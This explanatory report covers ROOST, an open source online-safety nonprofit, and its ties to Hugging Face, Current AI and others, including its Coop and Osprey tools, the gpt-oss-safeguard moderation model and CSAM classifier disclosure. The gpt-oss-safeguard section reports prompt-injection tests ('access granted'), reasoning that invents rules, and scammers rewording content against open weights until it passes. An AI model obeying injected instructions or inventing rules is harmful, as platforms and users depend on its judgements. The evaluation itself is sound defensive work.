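# How ROOST works with Hugging Face, Current AI, the Trust &amp; Safety Professional Association and the Tech Coalition

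## What ROOST builds and how other organizations take part

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a nonprofit organization that builds free software anyone can run to keep online services safe. It launched in Paris on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that the French government hosted. Much of what ROOST offers comes from outside its small staff. Technology companies supply code, AI models and money, foundations supply more money, and safety workers at other companies try the tools and report what breaks. The organizations around ROOST include Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for download; Current AI, which funds AI projects in the public interest; the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a membership body for people who work in online safety; and the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against the sexual exploitation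 of children online. Their ties to ROOST vary considerably, and some are informal.

### Trust and safety, and who can afford it

Trust and safety is the industry's name for preventing, finding and acting on abuse of an online service. Any site where strangers can post pictures or exchange messages will eventually attract spam, fraud, harassment and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The company that runs it has to write rules, notice when users break them, decide unclear cases, remove posts or suspend accounts, hear appeals and, for some crimes, report to the authorities. Nearly all of this runs on software that users never see: detectors that flag suspect posts, queues where human reviewers check them, and logs of their decisions.

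The largest platforms write that software themselves and keep it to themselves. Juliet Shen worked on safety products at Snap, Grindr and Google before becoming ROOST's head of product. She told Platformer in *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025) that most of the engineers and product managers the project's team interviewed were frustrated at having to build the same tools from scratch at every company.

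Smaller services buy safety tools from vendors or go without, and a vendor can stop serving them. In 2018 Twitter acquired Smyte, a startup that scanned content for abuse on behalf of clients such as GoFundMe, and cut those clients off thirty minutes after announcing the deal. Discord, a chat service that had used Smyte, suddenly had to build its own system. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and others had already built the same things, each on its own. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-society group, sees the same difficulty at nonprofit platforms and at platforms where no single company runs all the servers (Givens, Ruane and Bhatia, *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST*).

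ROOST builds open source software, whose code anyone may use, study, change and redistribute. Its backers cite computer security as a precedent. Most companies wrote their own defences in the 1980s and early 1990s, until free tools such as Snort, which detects network intrusions, and OpenSSL, which encrypts data in transit, became available to everyone. Attackers can read open code too, but Platformer argues that in security, having many readers mostly helped the defenders, who found and fixed flaws sooner, and that the low price led more companies to use the tools. The comparison is loose, since a spammer who gets past a filter has not necessarily exploited a bug that can be patched. But ROOST publishes only the tools. Each platform decides for itself what to forbid, and it can keep private the exact rules and thresholds that an abuser would most like to know.

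### From a Columbia project to a nonprofit

The idea for ROOST grew out of work at Columbia University. In October 2023, before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, worked with Columbia professor Camille François on an open letter that defended openness as a route to safer AI. More than 1,800 people signed it. A series of meetings followed, and the second, attended by over 45 experts and developers, helped set ROOST's priorities. Mozilla also gave the Columbia research what Surman and Bdeir, in *ROOST*, call "a small seed grant."

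Columbia's Institute of Global Politics housed the project while it took shape, and Shen worked on it within the university's Trust and Safety Tools Consortium, according to ROOST's *Meet Our Team*. François became ROOST's president. In *Launching ROOST*, a letter of thanks written after the launch, François credits the staff of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt with helping to turn exploratory research into a separate nonprofit within a few months.

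ROOST has given three figures for its initial funding. *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025), its launch press release, reported more than $27 million for its first four years. François wrote of $28 million. ROOST's review of its first hundred days gave $28.5 million "in funding and in-kind contributions". Counting in-kind contributions, which are goods or services rather than cash, may explain part of the difference. Each figure averages about $7 million a year over four years. None of these announcements breaks the total down by donor, which matters for assessing ROOST's independence.

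### Coop and Osprey

Coop is a system for reviewing content and acting on it. A platform sends it posts, images or accounts that users have reported or a detector has flagged. Coop sorts them into queues, sends each item to a suitable reviewer, shows the reviewer the context and records the decision. The result is an enforcement action, such as removing a post, and, for CSAM, a report to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Platforms can also use Coop to handle users' appeals and to set rules that act without human review.

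The code comes from Cove, a startup that ran moderation software for its customers as a hosted service. ROOST bought Cove's technology in July 2025 with donors' money and free legal work from Perkins Coie (ROOST, 2025). Nobody outside Cove could have run the product as it was, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it for organizations to install on their own servers. It released a first version on 10 February 2026 and version 1.0 on 9 June, according to the dates on its announcements.

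Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Cove and continued with Coop. A better-documented case is Kyodo, a messaging platform with a small team. Its users have sent over 700 million messages in two years. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) puts Kyodo's bill at $260 a month, 60% below the alternatives. Coop is free, so the money presumably goes on servers. In its first two weeks with Coop, Kyodo caught 19 threats to child safety that it would otherwise have missed. Another adopter, an unnamed organization that serves tens of millions of users, reported cutting its safety team's costs by about 95%. ROOST chose to publish these success stories, and two weeks at one company is a short trial, but they show that a small team can get the system running in days.

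On 9 November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry of more than 250 open projects, which governments, UN agencies and funders consult when they look for technology to adopt. The registry also includes Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. Coop is its first entry for trust and safety, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). The Alliance checks nine indicators, including licensing, ownership, documentation, privacy and the avoidance of harm. The listing can help a government office decide whether it may lawfully adopt and modify Coop, but it doesn't show how much abuse Coop will catch, which depends heavily on the detectors the office connects to it.

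Osprey works earlier in the process. It is a rules engine, a program that checks each event on a service, such as a new account, login or message, against conditions the safety team has written. A rule might match when many accounts post the same link within a few minutes. When events match, Osprey can trigger an action immediately. Investigators can also use it to understand what is happening across the platform and respond to many accounts together. A platform can use Osprey to stop large-scale abuse in real time and leave the cases that need human judgement to reviewers working in Coop.

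Discord developed Osprey for its own use and donated it to ROOST, which made the code open source in late 2025 and released version 1.0 on 28 January 2026. According to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*, Osprey's users include Discord, the social network Bluesky and Matrix, an open network for decentralized messaging. When it released version 1.1.0 later in 2026, ROOST reported that Osprey was processing more than 50 million events a day in production. Osprey had already been proven inside a large company before ROOST received it, whereas Coop, which is based on code ROOST bought from Cove, needed months of reconstruction.

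### Ways of taking part

Other organizations contribute money, code and AI models to ROOST, which has published least about the money. Discord contributed Osprey, and the games platform Roblox has shared a model that detects abusive speech in audio. Other developers, including OpenAI and the French company Mistral, have contributed AI models to the ROOST Model Community, where model makers and safety practitioners exchange tests and advice.

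A company can also keep its own technology and connect it to ROOST's. OpenAI did this on 16 November 2026, when it launched a Coop-compatible classifier that estimates whether an image contains CSAM. The classifier is free, but an organization must apply to OpenAI for access and show that it can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes Coop as the only free tool that provides both capabilities. Through Coop, OpenAI reaches small platforms that could not otherwise qualify for its classifier, and Coop's users get a detector that ROOST did not have to build.

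Adopting the software requires no agreement. Anyone can download Coop or Osprey, and ROOST says it does not know everyone who runs Coop. Users can contribute code, documentation or bug reports through the projects' public repositories, and more than 50 people have done so for Coop. ROOST relies on this help, and the delivery dates in its roadmap are based on assumptions about team size and engineering contributions. Individuals can also sit on the board or on the Technical Design Committee, which guides the projects' technical direction.

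ROOST's use of the word "partner" covers organizations in all of these groups. Its initial backers were founding partners, who made its creation possible, and launch partners, who joined them for the Paris announcement. Platformer reported at the time that partners had agreed to use the tools and contribute code, but that is unlikely to describe everyone on the list, which includes a policy group and several foundations. Companies can also take part without being partners. Notion was among the first users of Coop's technology, and Meta's open source system for matching known abusive files connects to Coop, but neither company was listed as a partner in Paris or on ROOST's later lists.

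In her launch letter, François named Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox as founding partners and listed five philanthropic backers: AI Collaborative, the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Project Liberty Institute and a group of organizations linked to Schmidt. Hugging Face and the Tech Coalition appear among seventeen launch partners. Current AI does not appear, although one of its founders, Martin Tisné, leads AI Collaborative. The letter does not mention the Trust & Safety Professional Association.

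| Organization | Launch letter, February 2025 | ROOST's partner lists, March and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Launch partner | Partner |
| Tech Coalition | Launch partner | Not listed |
| Current AI | Not listed (AI Collaborative is a founding partner) | Not listed (AI Collaborative is a founding partner) |
| Trust & Safety Professional Association | Not listed | Not listed |

Of ROOST's seventeen launch partners, only the Tech Coalition was missing from the *Who we work with* page in March 2026, and the home page listed the same names in June. ROOST has announced no break, and in November 2026 it thanked the "Technology Coalition" among the organizations whose tools and databases strengthen Coop, so the partner list is a poor guide to who works with ROOST. The omission seems more likely to reflect an oversight or a change in how the two describe their relationship than a quarrel.

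### How independent is ROOST of its corporate backers?

François wrote at the launch that technology companies are "fundamental partners" but that ROOST is "not a corporate membership organization". At the Linux Foundation, the best-known such organization in open source, companies pay annual dues and the largest payers appoint directors. ROOST's launch documents describe no dues or board seats that come with a donation, and foundations outnumber companies among its founding partners. ROOST is also a public charity under US tax law. It therefore does not seem to be a corporate membership organization in this narrow sense.

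The board fits it reasonably well. Smith of Discord chaired it at the launch and, according to the *Meet Our Team* page of June 2026, shared the chair by then with Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation. Smith and Vincent Courson, who leads child safety work at Google, were the only two of the ten directors from the four corporate founders. The other seven were François, Mozilla's president Mark Surman, Taiwan's first digital minister Audrey Tang, the former US chief technology officer Megan Smith, Angela Lungati of the civic technology nonprofit Ushahidi, the investor Jamil Jaffer and the communications strategist Niki Christoff. ROOST later announced three more directors, including the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The companies' directors cannot outvote the rest of the board, though a co-chair has more say over its agenda than the other directors do.

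The companies carry more weight on the technical committee. Employees of Roblox, Discord and OpenAI held three of its eight seats in June 2026, and an employee of GitHub, a launch partner, held a fourth. Under ROOST's rules, the board appoints the members, and the committee works out the roadmap in consultation with staff and each project's maintainers. But François announced in February 2025 that the company Roblox would co-chair the committee, and Naren Koneru of Roblox now does, which makes the seat look as if it belongs to a backer. A good defence of the arrangement is that people who have run safety systems for hundreds of millions of users mostly work at large companies, and a committee without them would know less. It still gives those companies some influence over what ROOST builds first.

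Financial influence is harder to judge because, without a breakdown by donor, an outsider cannot tell whether the four companies gave a tenth of the initial funds or most of them. In *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, published in December 2025, François promised that the board would "anchor the organization's independence", but the announcement includes no terms to support this, such as a cap on corporate money or a rule on when a director must stand aside. Any such influence may become visible only when the first four years of funding run out in early 2029 and ROOST has to ask for more.

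Surman and Bdeir hoped that ROOST would both complement the big commercial AI labs and act as a counterpoint to them. Complementing them is easier, because Google and OpenAI are among ROOST's founders.

The strongest safeguard is probably the licence. ROOST controls the official repositories, but anyone may fork the projects, that is, copy the code and develop it separately. ROOST calls this "a very real check" on its power. If a corporate backer steered Coop toward its own needs, the other users could move to a fork. It is unclear how many would have the staff to do so, since Coop exists largely for platforms with few engineers to spare. A fork would also include only the code, so OpenAI would still decide who could use its classifier.

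## Current AI: shared origins, separate budgets and roles

When ROOST's first four years of funding run out, Current AI will be an obvious place to ask for more. Current AI launched at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, a day after ROOST, with commitments of $400 million, about fourteen times ROOST's initial funding. The two share some donors, and Current AI named trust and safety as one of the subjects it meant to support. But they have no documented grant, contract or joint project with each other.

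### Who pays and who decides

Current AI is a nonprofit partnership of governments, companies and foundations. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the partnership's aim as a "public option" for AI, open and free to anyone, alongside the systems that private companies sell. The backers do not expect a financial return.

The launch release, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists seven core partners: the French government, AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. It lists Hugging Face among five "supporters" below them. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, took the lower label to mean that the supporters had promised less money. France and eight other countries, among them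 Germany, Kenya and Chile, are "country partners". The eight pledged to support the partnership and promote AI in the public interest, but they may not be paying into it. Stanciuc puts the French contribution at €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total. The release does not break down the rest by donor.

It is less clear who decides how to spend the money. Martin Tisné founded Current AI and was chair of its board by October 2025. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, previously led AI strategy at Mozilla and joined in January 2026, according to Graham in *Open Source Is Mischief*, an MIT podcast transcript. The launch release does not list the directors or include a procedure for choosing grants or a rule on whether a large donor gets a board seat. Outsiders can see how many of ROOST's board members are company employees.

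### Pledges and spending

The $2.5 billion often cited for Current AI is a fundraising goal for its first five years. Donors have committed $400 million. It is unclear how much Current AI has spent, but Stanciuc reported in July 2026, seventeen months after the launch, that it had only just started.

Descriptions of the organization tend to blur these differences. Kahn called the $400 million an "initial endowment", a term that usually means money already invested to produce an income. The MacArthur Foundation called it an "initial $400 million investment". EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, later wrote that Current AI "is mobilizing $2.5 billion", which a reader could mistake for money in hand. Stanciuc put commitments in July 2026 at a little over $400 million. If so, the total had barely changed since the launch, and Current AI still needed about $2.1 billion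 to meet its goal.

### What Current AI funds and builds

At the launch, Current AI divided its plans into three areas. The first, data, means wider access to valuable datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. Tisné told Kahn that data is a bigger bottleneck than computing power, because much of what a model would need to help with cancer research, for example, is not on the internet. Governments often hold such records, but the public cannot easily use them, and opening them up would require strong privacy protections.

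Under openness, Current AI promised to support open standards and tools. Tisné also wanted to fund smaller models for specific uses, arguing that they use less energy and are easier for developers to check for bias. Accountability covers transparency, public engagement, and audits of models and datasets.

The Current AI release lists trust and safety as a focus area, next to AI auditing. ROOST's software would fit best under openness. ROOST's research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, which it announced in November 2026, could probably also qualify under accountability.

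Bdeir has since described the strategy as "fund, build, bridge". Current AI gives grants to people who make technology in the public interest, builds some of it with partners, and tries to turn scattered projects into a movement. One of the first grant programmes supports AI that preserves and enriches cultures instead of making them all look alike. Bdeir traces it to an attempt to use an image generator to make a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends each day's fast in Ramadan. The picture showed tiny portions, orange hummus and nothing to drink. Bdeir spent most of a day trying to find out why, and blamed training images that reflect Western ideas of the Middle East.

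At the start of July 2026, Current AI published the Gap Map, an index of open source AI meant to show where new work would be most useful. According to Willison's *Open Source AI Gap Map* (2026), the first version describes 421 products from 228 organizations in detail: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. Another 24,400 items have no category or score yet, so the detailed part covers under 2% of what Current AI has collected. The data is free to reuse, and other funders could check it before paying for something that already exists.

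Current AI has also released its own product, a prototype chatbot called Alpha Chat. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes it as the first milestone of AI Potluck, a twelve-month project to build an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open source components. Current AI and its partners built the chatbot in seven weeks on Apertus, an open language model that EPFL developed with ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person. Users can see how much time and energy they have spent, watch which tools the system is using, and delete all their data with one click. EPFL does not say how many people use it.

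### The links with ROOST

Three organizations are among the main backers of both bodies, and Hugging Face supports both at a lower level.

| Backer | Role in Current AI at launch | Role in ROOST at launch |
|---|---|---|
| AI Collaborative | Core partner | Founding partner |
| Google | Core partner | Founding partner |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Core partner | Founding partner |
| Hugging Face | Supporter | Launch partner |
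| French government | Core partner | Summit host, not a listed partner |
| Ford Foundation, MacArthur Foundation, Salesforce | Core partners | Not listed |
| Discord, OpenAI, Roblox, Knight Foundation | Not listed | Founding partners |

AI Collaborative is the most direct institutional link between ROOST and Current AI. It belongs to the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Tisné is its chief executive. It supports ROOST and Current AI separately, and this shared support does not mean that either funds the other.

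Tisné also had a role in the summit itself, as France's special envoy for public interest AI. In the launch letter, François thanked him as a backer of ROOST and as one of the envoys who hosted its launch. She also thanked President Macron's team for making ROOST "a key outcome" of the summit. The letter quotes Tisné's view that AI in the public interest requires safety tools that everyone can use, including organizations with few resources.

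Tisné appeared with ROOST again in October 2025, on a panel at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, where ROOST and OpenAI presented an open model for content moderation. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* identifies Tisné only as chief executive of AI Collaborative. In a Bluesky post on 31 October, ROOST (2025) added the title "Chair of the Board at Current AI" and thanked Tisné for "contributions towards this work in open source and AI". This is ROOST's clearest public mention of Current AI, but it is a courtesy to a speaker and not evidence that Current AI had paid for the model. Current AI had hardly begun to spend money nine months later.

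Bdeir's connection to ROOST began before she joined Current AI. In February 2025, when she and Surman both worked at Mozilla, they wrote Mozilla's welcome to ROOST. They presented ROOST as a product of the network of more than 100 open source AI organizations that Mozilla had been bringing together. Bdeir moved to Current AI eleven months later. The endorsement therefore came from Mozilla, but it shows that Current AI's chief executive knows ROOST well and thinks highly of it.

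The two organizations also draw on some of the same research. In a text that The Living Library reprinted, Current AI names experts at the Columbia Convening among the sources for its Gap Map. That series of meetings helped shape ROOST.

Such connections are common in a small field. Fidji Simo signed the open letter supporting Current AI as head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, while also sitting on OpenAI's board. By October 2025, Simo was running OpenAI's applications business and helped promote the model presented in Paris. These connections don't show that Instacart funds ROOST, and the careers of Tisné and Bdeir are not much stronger evidence of a financial tie.

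There is no direct evidence of a collaboration between ROOST and Current AI in the places where one would expect to find it. Current AI is not on the partner lists that ROOST published in 2026, and no headline on ROOST's blog up to November 2026 mentions it, although ROOST regularly uses the blog to announce collaborations much smaller than a grant from Current AI would be. EPFL credits Alpha Chat to contributions from "the global open-source AI community" without listing the contributors, so its account does not establish whether ROOST took part. Current AI could also have made an unannounced grant, because ROOST does not publish what each donor gives. On the present evidence, though, the most likely explanation is that the two have friends and donors in common but have not yet worked together.

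### A funder and a tool builder

Current AI mainly funds and connects other people's work across many fields, while ROOST employs engineers to build and maintain software for one field. Grants usually have an end date, but platforms that install Coop or Osprey will need repairs and updates for as long as they run the software. ROOST has also promised to keep versions without AI features available for organizations that prefer them. The two organizations' roles overlap somewhat, since Current AI has now built a chatbot and ROOST also brings together people who make safety models. Still, their differences suggest that each could benefit from what the other has.

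Suppose an agriculture ministry wants a free chatbot that answers farmers' questions about crop disease in a language that commercial models handle badly. Current AI could pay a local team to collect text and photographs and adapt an open model such as Apertus. Once the chatbot opened to the public, the team would face familiar safety problems. Some farmers would write about suicide, fraudsters might open hundreds of accounts to generate fake loan offers, and somebody would eventually upload an abusive image.

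The team could take most of the software it needs from ROOST. ROOST and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, have released an open source guardrail for suicide prevention that checks conversations as they happen. The team would have to test it in the farmers' language before relying on it. Osprey could pick out the fraudsters' accounts by their shared behaviour, and Coop could send the image to a human reviewer and help prepare a report. All of this software is free to download, but the team would have to pay for servers, tests and reviewers who can read the language. A grant from Current AI could cover those expenses.

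To combine the two sets of tools, the team would have to decide whether to keep flagged material after a user deletes it, for how long, and how to tell users. A chatbot designed around privacy should keep as little as possible, but a moderation system needs some record of what happened. If the ministry copied Alpha Chat's one-click deletion, a reviewer might find that the user had already erased a flagged conversation.

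In the same case, the organizations could also compete for money. If Coop needed a new feature for reviewing long conversations, ROOST could ask the McGovern Foundation to pay for it, arguing that every later chatbot would benefit. Current AI could ask the same foundation to support the ministry's chatbot, with safety work included in the budget. A foundation with a single budget for open AI might well fund only one. The timing makes this more likely, because Current AI's five-year fundraising period runs until early 2030 and ROOST will need new money before then.

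ROOST and Current AI are less likely to compete for government money. Bdeir told the MIT podcast that "we can't sell openness for its safety values on its own". According to Graham's transcript, Bdeir thinks resilience and sovereignty sell better, since many governments worry that political decisions in Washington could affect the American technology companies they rely on. ROOST's appeal rests mostly on safety, and no government is among its founding partners. Current AI could therefore raise public money that ROOST would struggle to get alone.

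It is unclear whether much of that money would go to safety tools. A grant-maker that finds safety hard to sell may also give it low priority. Current AI named trust and safety as a focus in 2025, but its culture grants, Gap Map and chatbot all have other main purposes. A grant from Current AI also wouldn't free ROOST from its corporate backers, since Google is also a core partner of Current AI.

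## Hugging Face: hosting, testing and documenting safety models

Unlike Current AI, Hugging Face has a public record of joint work with ROOST. It hosts a safety model that ROOST tested, it helped run a hackathon, and its researchers have argued alongside ROOST's staff that companies should disclose how well their child-safety models work.

### What a model hub does

A trained AI model is essentially a set of large files of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets other people download and run those files. Hugging Face's hub is a website where developers upload such files, with a page describing each model. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) says the hub has over two million models, most with some documentation.

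One small example is *Qwen3-CSAM-Guard-0.6b-v1*, a text classifier that detects requests to generate CSAM. Its maker, urtho, provides a few lines of code for loading it and suggests using it to check each request before an image generator makes a picture. A developer could have it working in an afternoon, but would have to test separately whether it catches enough of those requests, because being hosted on the hub doesn't guarantee quality.

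In *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech*, Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, explained at ROOST's launch why the company was backing it. Jernite argued that AI companies tend to guard safety techniques as a competitive advantage. Small developers can rarely afford to build their own, ready-made products may not suit them, and some vendors refuse them access. Jernite also argued that every safety measure trades some people's interests against others', and that large companies that make those choices in private tend to neglect marginalized groups. Open tools let outsiders criticize the choices, and if many companies use the same tools, that criticism can improve practice across the industry.

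Jernite hoped for tools at every stage of development, from choosing training data to running a finished app. ROOST has so far concentrated on the last stage. Coop and Osprey both deal with what users do on a live service. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in such tools, because open models are more attractive to businesses when they can run them safely.

ROOST has described Hugging Face's status inconsistently. François listed the company as a launch partner in February 2025, and ten months later *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, called it a founding member. The new label does not seem to have changed what Hugging Face does.

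### gpt-oss-safeguard

The clearest example of the partnership is gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that judges whether text breaks a written rule. OpenAI trained the model and released it on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, ROOST, Discord and the moderation company SafetyKit collaborated on it. ROOST tested the model before release, and Hugging Face hosts the weights. The licence lets anyone use and modify the weights, and OpenAI cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

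Most moderation models learn one fixed set of rules during training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the platform supplies its own rules each time it uses the model, which ROOST calls "bring your own policy". Suppose a gardening forum allows members to discuss banned pesticides but not to sell or send them. A moderator gives the model this rule and a post whose writer offers to mail a bottle of banned weedkiller to anybody who asks. The model might answer that the post breaks the rule because it offers to send the weedkiller, even without a price. It should allow a post asking why the weedkiller was banned. If the forum later forbids the whole subject, the moderator rewrites the rule and the model applies it to the next post, whereas a conventional classifier would need retraining on new examples.

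OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, the company's internal moderation model, and with several general models. In the hardest test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels on every policy. The other two tests used public datasets, and OpenAI reported their results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that break the rules) with recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags).

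| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% is better than it sounds, because a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. The gain of 11 to 14 points over the gpt-oss models, from which OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, is more informative. The smaller version also does nearly as well as the larger one, which helps platforms with little money for hardware. The general models in the table date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how newer ones would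 compare.

The released model, gpt-oss-safeguard, is closely related to OpenAI's internal model, Safety Reasoner, but OpenAI lists the two separately, and Safety Reasoner scored six points higher on the hardest test. ROOST's description of the release as a chance to study a moderation model that important products already use is therefore only partly true. ROOST also said that gpt-oss-safeguard handled different policies with skill and nuance, but its announcement gives no figures to support this.

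OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Running gpt-oss-safeguard on every post also takes a lot of time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster models to decide which content its internal reasoning model should check. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can include invented content, such as a rule that is not in the platform's policy. A moderator who copies that reasoning into a reply to a user may cite a rule that doesn't exist.

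User messages can also override gpt-oss-safeguard's instructions. In one test, a message tried to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger version resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. This weakness may matter more than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI considers it less important because the public is not supposed to chat with the model, but a moderation model reads whatever the public posts, and some abusers will address instructions to it. A platform should test its own setup for this before letting the model act without human review.

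### The hackathon and the Model Community

ROOST opened its Model Community on the day of the release. On 8 December 2025, ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held a hackathon in San Francisco for 75 people from technology companies, universities and nonprofits. Participants could refine their own policies with open models, measure the models' performance and cost, or build an application. OpenAI offered up to $50,000 in credits for its paid services to selected participants.

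One team asked gpt-oss-safeguard to judge controversial statements without giving it a policy, to find out which preferences it had absorbed in training. Those preferences could affect its decisions where a platform's policy is vague. Another team tested policies and prompts in languages other than English, with humanitarian aid in mind. OpenAI had tested the model's multilingual ability only on general exam questions, where the larger version scored up to 85% in Spanish but 60% in Yoruba. A third project was an assistant for staff who review users' appeals. Chang and colleagues don't report what the teams found, so the event is stronger evidence of interest in the model than of how well it performs.

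They also reported that gpt-oss-safeguard had passed 40,000 downloads a month by then, while FalconsAI's filter for sexual images, a much simpler classifier, had 90.5 million. Those figures are now a year old, but the gap suggests that many developers just wanted a ready-made filter.

The community has since added models for other jobs. Roblox contributed a classifier that detects personal information. On 6 October 2026, Musubi, a company that makes moderation tools, added PolicyLM. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes it as a model that reads a platform's policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories. PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, and doesn't write out its reasoning, so it is fast enough for live chat but gives moderators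 scores without explanations.

ROOST and Musubi published a guide with it that covers four questions about any model: how accurate it is on the platform's own policy, what it costs at the platform's scale, how fast it runs, and how easily the team can adjust it when the policy changes. The guide also explains how to combine models. Suppose a game's players send a million messages a day. PolicyLM could score them all, and the game could allow messages that score below 0.2 and block those above 0.9. If 2% scored in between, gpt-oss-safeguard would have to check only those 20,000, and human reviewers could decide any that remained unclear. OpenAI's internal system follows much the same principle.

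Musubi co-wrote a guide to choosing models while offering one of the candidates, so readers have reason to treat its recommendations with some care. The two organizations gave people a way to check them. For ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026), an online workshop on 27 October, they asked participants to bring one section of their rules and three to five examples, and planned to run these through several open models to see where the models disagreed. This is a good way to find ambiguous rules, but five examples are too few to measure accuracy, because a model that gets one post in five wrong will still judge all five correctly about a third of the time.

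### What buyers of child-safety models cannot learn

A platform can't collect CSAM to test a classifier, the way it might collect a few hundred spam messages to test a spam model, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. Buyers of a CSAM classifier therefore depend heavily on what its maker discloses. In April 2026, François and colleagues argued that makers disclose far too little. The five authors work at ROOST, Hugging Face and Cornell University. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, proposed the model card in 2019 with Timnit Gebru and others. A model card is a short document that states a model's intended use, measured performance and limitations, and it has become normal in most of the AI industry.

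Buyers often can't find out what kind of classifier they are getting. Some developers train on abuse images that an organization such as NCMEC has verified. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, so they don't have to handle illegal images. The combined approach can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. Buyers also usually can't learn how often a classifier misses AI-generated images, whether it works as well on video as on photographs, or whether skin tone affects its accuracy.

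This makes it hard to choose a threshold, the score above which the system sends an image to a reviewer. If it is too high, the team misses abuse, and if it is too low, reviewers get more harmless images than they can handle. François and colleagues say that organizations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they cannot evaluate them or work out how to integrate them.

Makers of CSAM classifiers have little commercial incentive to publish model cards. Developers of general AI models published them partly to win customers from hundreds of rivals, but fewer than five commercial classifiers detect previously unidentified CSAM. Most platforms that disclose which one they use name Safer, from the child-safety organization Thorn, or Google's Content Safety API. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists the same two.

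### Does openness help abusers?

Critics of openness in this field object that abusers will read whatever defenders publish. In *Open by Design*, Bertucio responds for ROOST that the code of its own tools does not reveal a platform's signals or rules.

The answer works less well for open-weight models. A scammer can download gpt-oss-safeguard and reword a scam in private until the model no longer flags it, without risking an account. The scammer would have to guess the platform's exact instructions and thresholds, but many platforms publish their rules, so the guess may be close. This is a drawback of releasing the weights. A platform can reduce it by also using signals that don't depend on wording, such as the age of an account or how many messages it sends.

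A model card reveals much less than the model does. François and colleagues add that attackers find weaknesses anyway, so defenders should build several layers of protection rather than rely on secrecy. A classifier's blind spot may last until it is next trained, but its card contains only averages. An offender who learns that a classifier misses 15% of abusive images still doesn't know whether it will miss a particular one. A safety team can use the same number to decide how much human review it needs. Disclosure therefore seems to help defenders more than attackers.

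A separate objection is that these models have no standard test. The images are illegal to hold, experts have to label them, and the kinds of abuse keep changing. No company wants to be first to publish imperfect results when its competitors publish nothing. François and colleagues reply that a card can report whatever tests the maker has run, along with the tests' flaws.

For the longer term, they propose closed evaluation servers. An organization that can legally hold the material, such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, would keep a secure collection of verified images. Developers would submit their models without seeing the images and get back results in a standard format, broken down by content type and by the children's age, gender and skin tone. Hospitals already let researchers analyse sensitive records in a similar way. The plan depends on companies agreeing to submit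 their models and on somebody paying to keep the collection up to date, and neither is certain.

### OpenAI's model card

OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its CSAM image classifier on 16 November, seven months after the joint article. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. Hugging Face contributed to the argument for the card but does not distribute the model, because the weights remain private. Approved organizations use the classifier through OpenAI's servers.

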